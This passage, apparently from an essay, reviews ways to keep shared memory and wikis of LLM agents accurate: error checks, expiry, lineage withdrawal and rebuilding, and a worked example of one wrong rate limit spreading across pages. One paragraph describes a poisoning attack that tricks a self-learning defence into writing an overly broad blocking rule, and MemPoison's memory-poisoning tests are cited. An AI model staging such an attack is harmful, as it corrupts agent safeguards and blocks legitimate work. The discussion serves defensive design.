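The test removed the rules and the repairs together, so it doesn't show which helped. It also doesn't show that the pages became more truthful. Broken links and malformed references made up 58% to 84% of the errors the system found, while unsupported facts and contradictions made up 8% to 20%. The agent navigates by following links, so working links may explain much of the gain.

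The check for unsupported facts can also miss errors, because it compares a page with a digest of the source. A model may have made mistakes in the digest, and a page that repeats them would pass. Gene Ontology curators avoid this problem by tracing each inference to an experiment. An agent could similarly go back to the original article, which LLM-Wiki keeps.

Rules learned from errors can also do harm. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an attack on a defence that learns from the attacks it encounters. Without touching the defence's memory, the attacker stages a real attack that leads the defence to write a rule so broad that it blocks legitimate work from then on. A strange document could similarly add an overly broad rule to an Error Book, for instance one that forbids a kind of claim that is usually correct. Someone should therefore read the rules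 now and then, which is much less work than reading the pages.

Building such a wiki takes a lot of computation, because a model has to select and rewrite pages for every source passage. Answering a question took 15 to 27 seconds, about as long as with ordinary retrieval. Ming and colleagues expect problems when a wiki reaches tens of thousands of pages and its indexes become hard to use.

### Expiry

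Expiry takes the least work of any form of upkeep and has the least evidence behind it. GitHub's 28-day limit resembles the Gene Ontology's one-year limit on electronic annotations. *TRACE* gives each statement its own period of validity, which suits a hotel booking better than a fixed limit would. *MemPoison* tested a defence that combines the age of entries with trust scores and pattern filters. The defence reduced the attackers' success rate from 63% to 27%, but it is unknown how much of the reduction came from age.

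The case for expiry therefore rests mainly on analogy and on the copying model, in which expiry helps only if agents write the replacements from original sources. Expiry also removes correct entries that agents seldom need. Under a 28-day limit, for example, a note about an annual tax return would expire long before anyone needed it again.

### Withdrawing a lineage and rebuilding it

When a source turns out to be wrong, *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) first withdraws everything derived from it, so that no agent can use a doubtful entry during the repair. It then rebuilds what it can from the remaining sources, checks each new version and restores only those that pass. An entry that depends on another rebuilt entry has to wait for that one.

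The MemoRepair paper compares its system with six existing memory systems, including Mem0 and Graphiti, after a source is deleted or corrected, or a software interface changes. The existing systems left 70% to 94% of the affected entries available to agents, while MemoRepair left none. That result follows from MemoRepair's design as long as it has recorded every link, so the amount of useful material it could restore is more interesting.

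After a correction, MemoRepair restored 45% of the derived entries it tried to save in one set of tasks and 33% in another. After a deletion, it restored 22% and 5%. Attempting every possible repair would have used up to 1.75 times the resources and restored only slightly more, so most of the losses were unavoidable. For example, an entry that needs a deleted source cannot be rebuilt.

The result also depends heavily on complete records. When Zhao and colleagues removed 1% of the links at random, 18% of the affected entries stayed in use. With 5% missing, 62% did. These shares are so high because one missing link hides every entry further down the chain.

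Ameur and colleagues ran into the opposite problem, that complete records lead to too much deletion. If each memory rests on *f* messages and a user asks the system to forget a random share *p* of all messages, the share of memories lost is roughly

$$1-(1-p)^f$$

Forgetting 1% of the messages removes about 4% of the memories if each memory is based on four messages, but 63% if each is based on a hundred. The measured results were close. Forgetting 1% of the messages erased 73.0% of the memories when the model summarised whole sessions and also read its earlier summaries, and 3.8% when it wrote from four messages at a time.

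Losing that many memories cut the agent's answer-quality score from 27.8 to 13.8. Rewriting the lost summaries from the surviving messages took 19 minutes and restored the score to 27.9. With short windows, the agent scored 31.8 before any deletion and 30.7 after, so short notes written close to the evidence gave better answers in both cases. The benefit of short windows is the most practical finding in this area because using them requires no new software. Wang and colleagues' agents are an extreme case of the same approach, since they wrote guidance for one task and then discarded it.

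Ameur and colleagues wanted to protect privacy, which means removing every entry that might contain a secret. Correcting an error allows a milder response. The system can flag the descendants as doubtful, let an agent recheck them, and keep the ones that turn out to be right.

### One wrong note in a team wiki

An invented example shows how the main measures differ. A company's agents share a wiki. The guide from its payment provider allows 100 requests per minute, but an agent misreads this as 1,000, and other agents build on its page:

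| Page | Content | Written from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The provider allows 1,000 requests per minute. | The provider's guide |
| 2 | Send invoices at 900 requests per minute. | Page 1 |
| 3 | The 18,000 month-end invoices take 20 minutes. | Page 2 and the invoice records |
| 4 | Start the month-end run at 11:30 p.m. to finish by midnight. | Page 3 |
| 5 | New staff should know that the limit is 1,000 per minute. | Pages 1 and 2 |
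| 6 | The provider's support desk closes on Sundays. | An email, read while page 1 was open |

At a safe 90 requests per minute, the run would take 3 hours and 20 minutes and would have to start by 8:40 p.m. Of pages 1 to 6, only page 6 is right.

Suppose the wiki doesn't have the last column. An agent rereads the guide and corrects page 1. It searches for "1,000" and finds page 5, but pages 2, 3 and 4 stay wrong because none of them contains that number. A later agent may read page 2 and conclude that the corrected limit is a mistake.

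With a source field, all five pages still go wrong at first. But the agent that corrects page 1 can search for pages that cite it and find pages 2 and 5, then page 3, and then page 4. A reader of page 5 can also see that pages 1 and 2 are not independent. This takes one line per page and a few searches. A field that gave only the author and date would not have helped.

**A rule against citing derived pages** requires the agent that writes page 2 to open the guide, where it will probably see the right limit and correct page 1 as well. If agents misread the guide 5% of the time, the four later pages contain 0.2 errors on average instead of four. This assumes the misreadings are independent. If the guide's layout causes the same misreading every time, all four pages can still be wrong. The rule also makes agents do more work. If the guide is 8,000 tokens long and a wiki page 200, reading the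 guide instead of a wiki page four times adds about 31,000 tokens, and the agent that writes page 4 has to redo the whole calculation.

Nobody seems to have tested this rule on a shared wiki. The closest evidence is Liu's experiment, in which notes written from the full record were much more useful than notes written from earlier notes.

**With lineage deletion,** correcting page 1 withdraws pages 2 to 5 at once. No agent can then start the run at the wrong time, although for a while the wiki has no start time. If the system records everything a writer had open, it also withdraws page 6, which is correct and stays missing until an agent rewrites it from the email. If the link between pages 2 and 3 is missing, pages 3 and 4 stay in place, and the run still starts at 11:30.

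For a small wiki that people read, the source field is probably enough, because someone can follow the links by hand in minutes. The ban on derived sources is worth the extra tokens on pages where a mistake would do serious harm, such as page 4. Lineage deletion makes most sense in a large store that no person reads. The system has to record the links itself from the start, because it cannot reliably reconstruct them once an error has spread.
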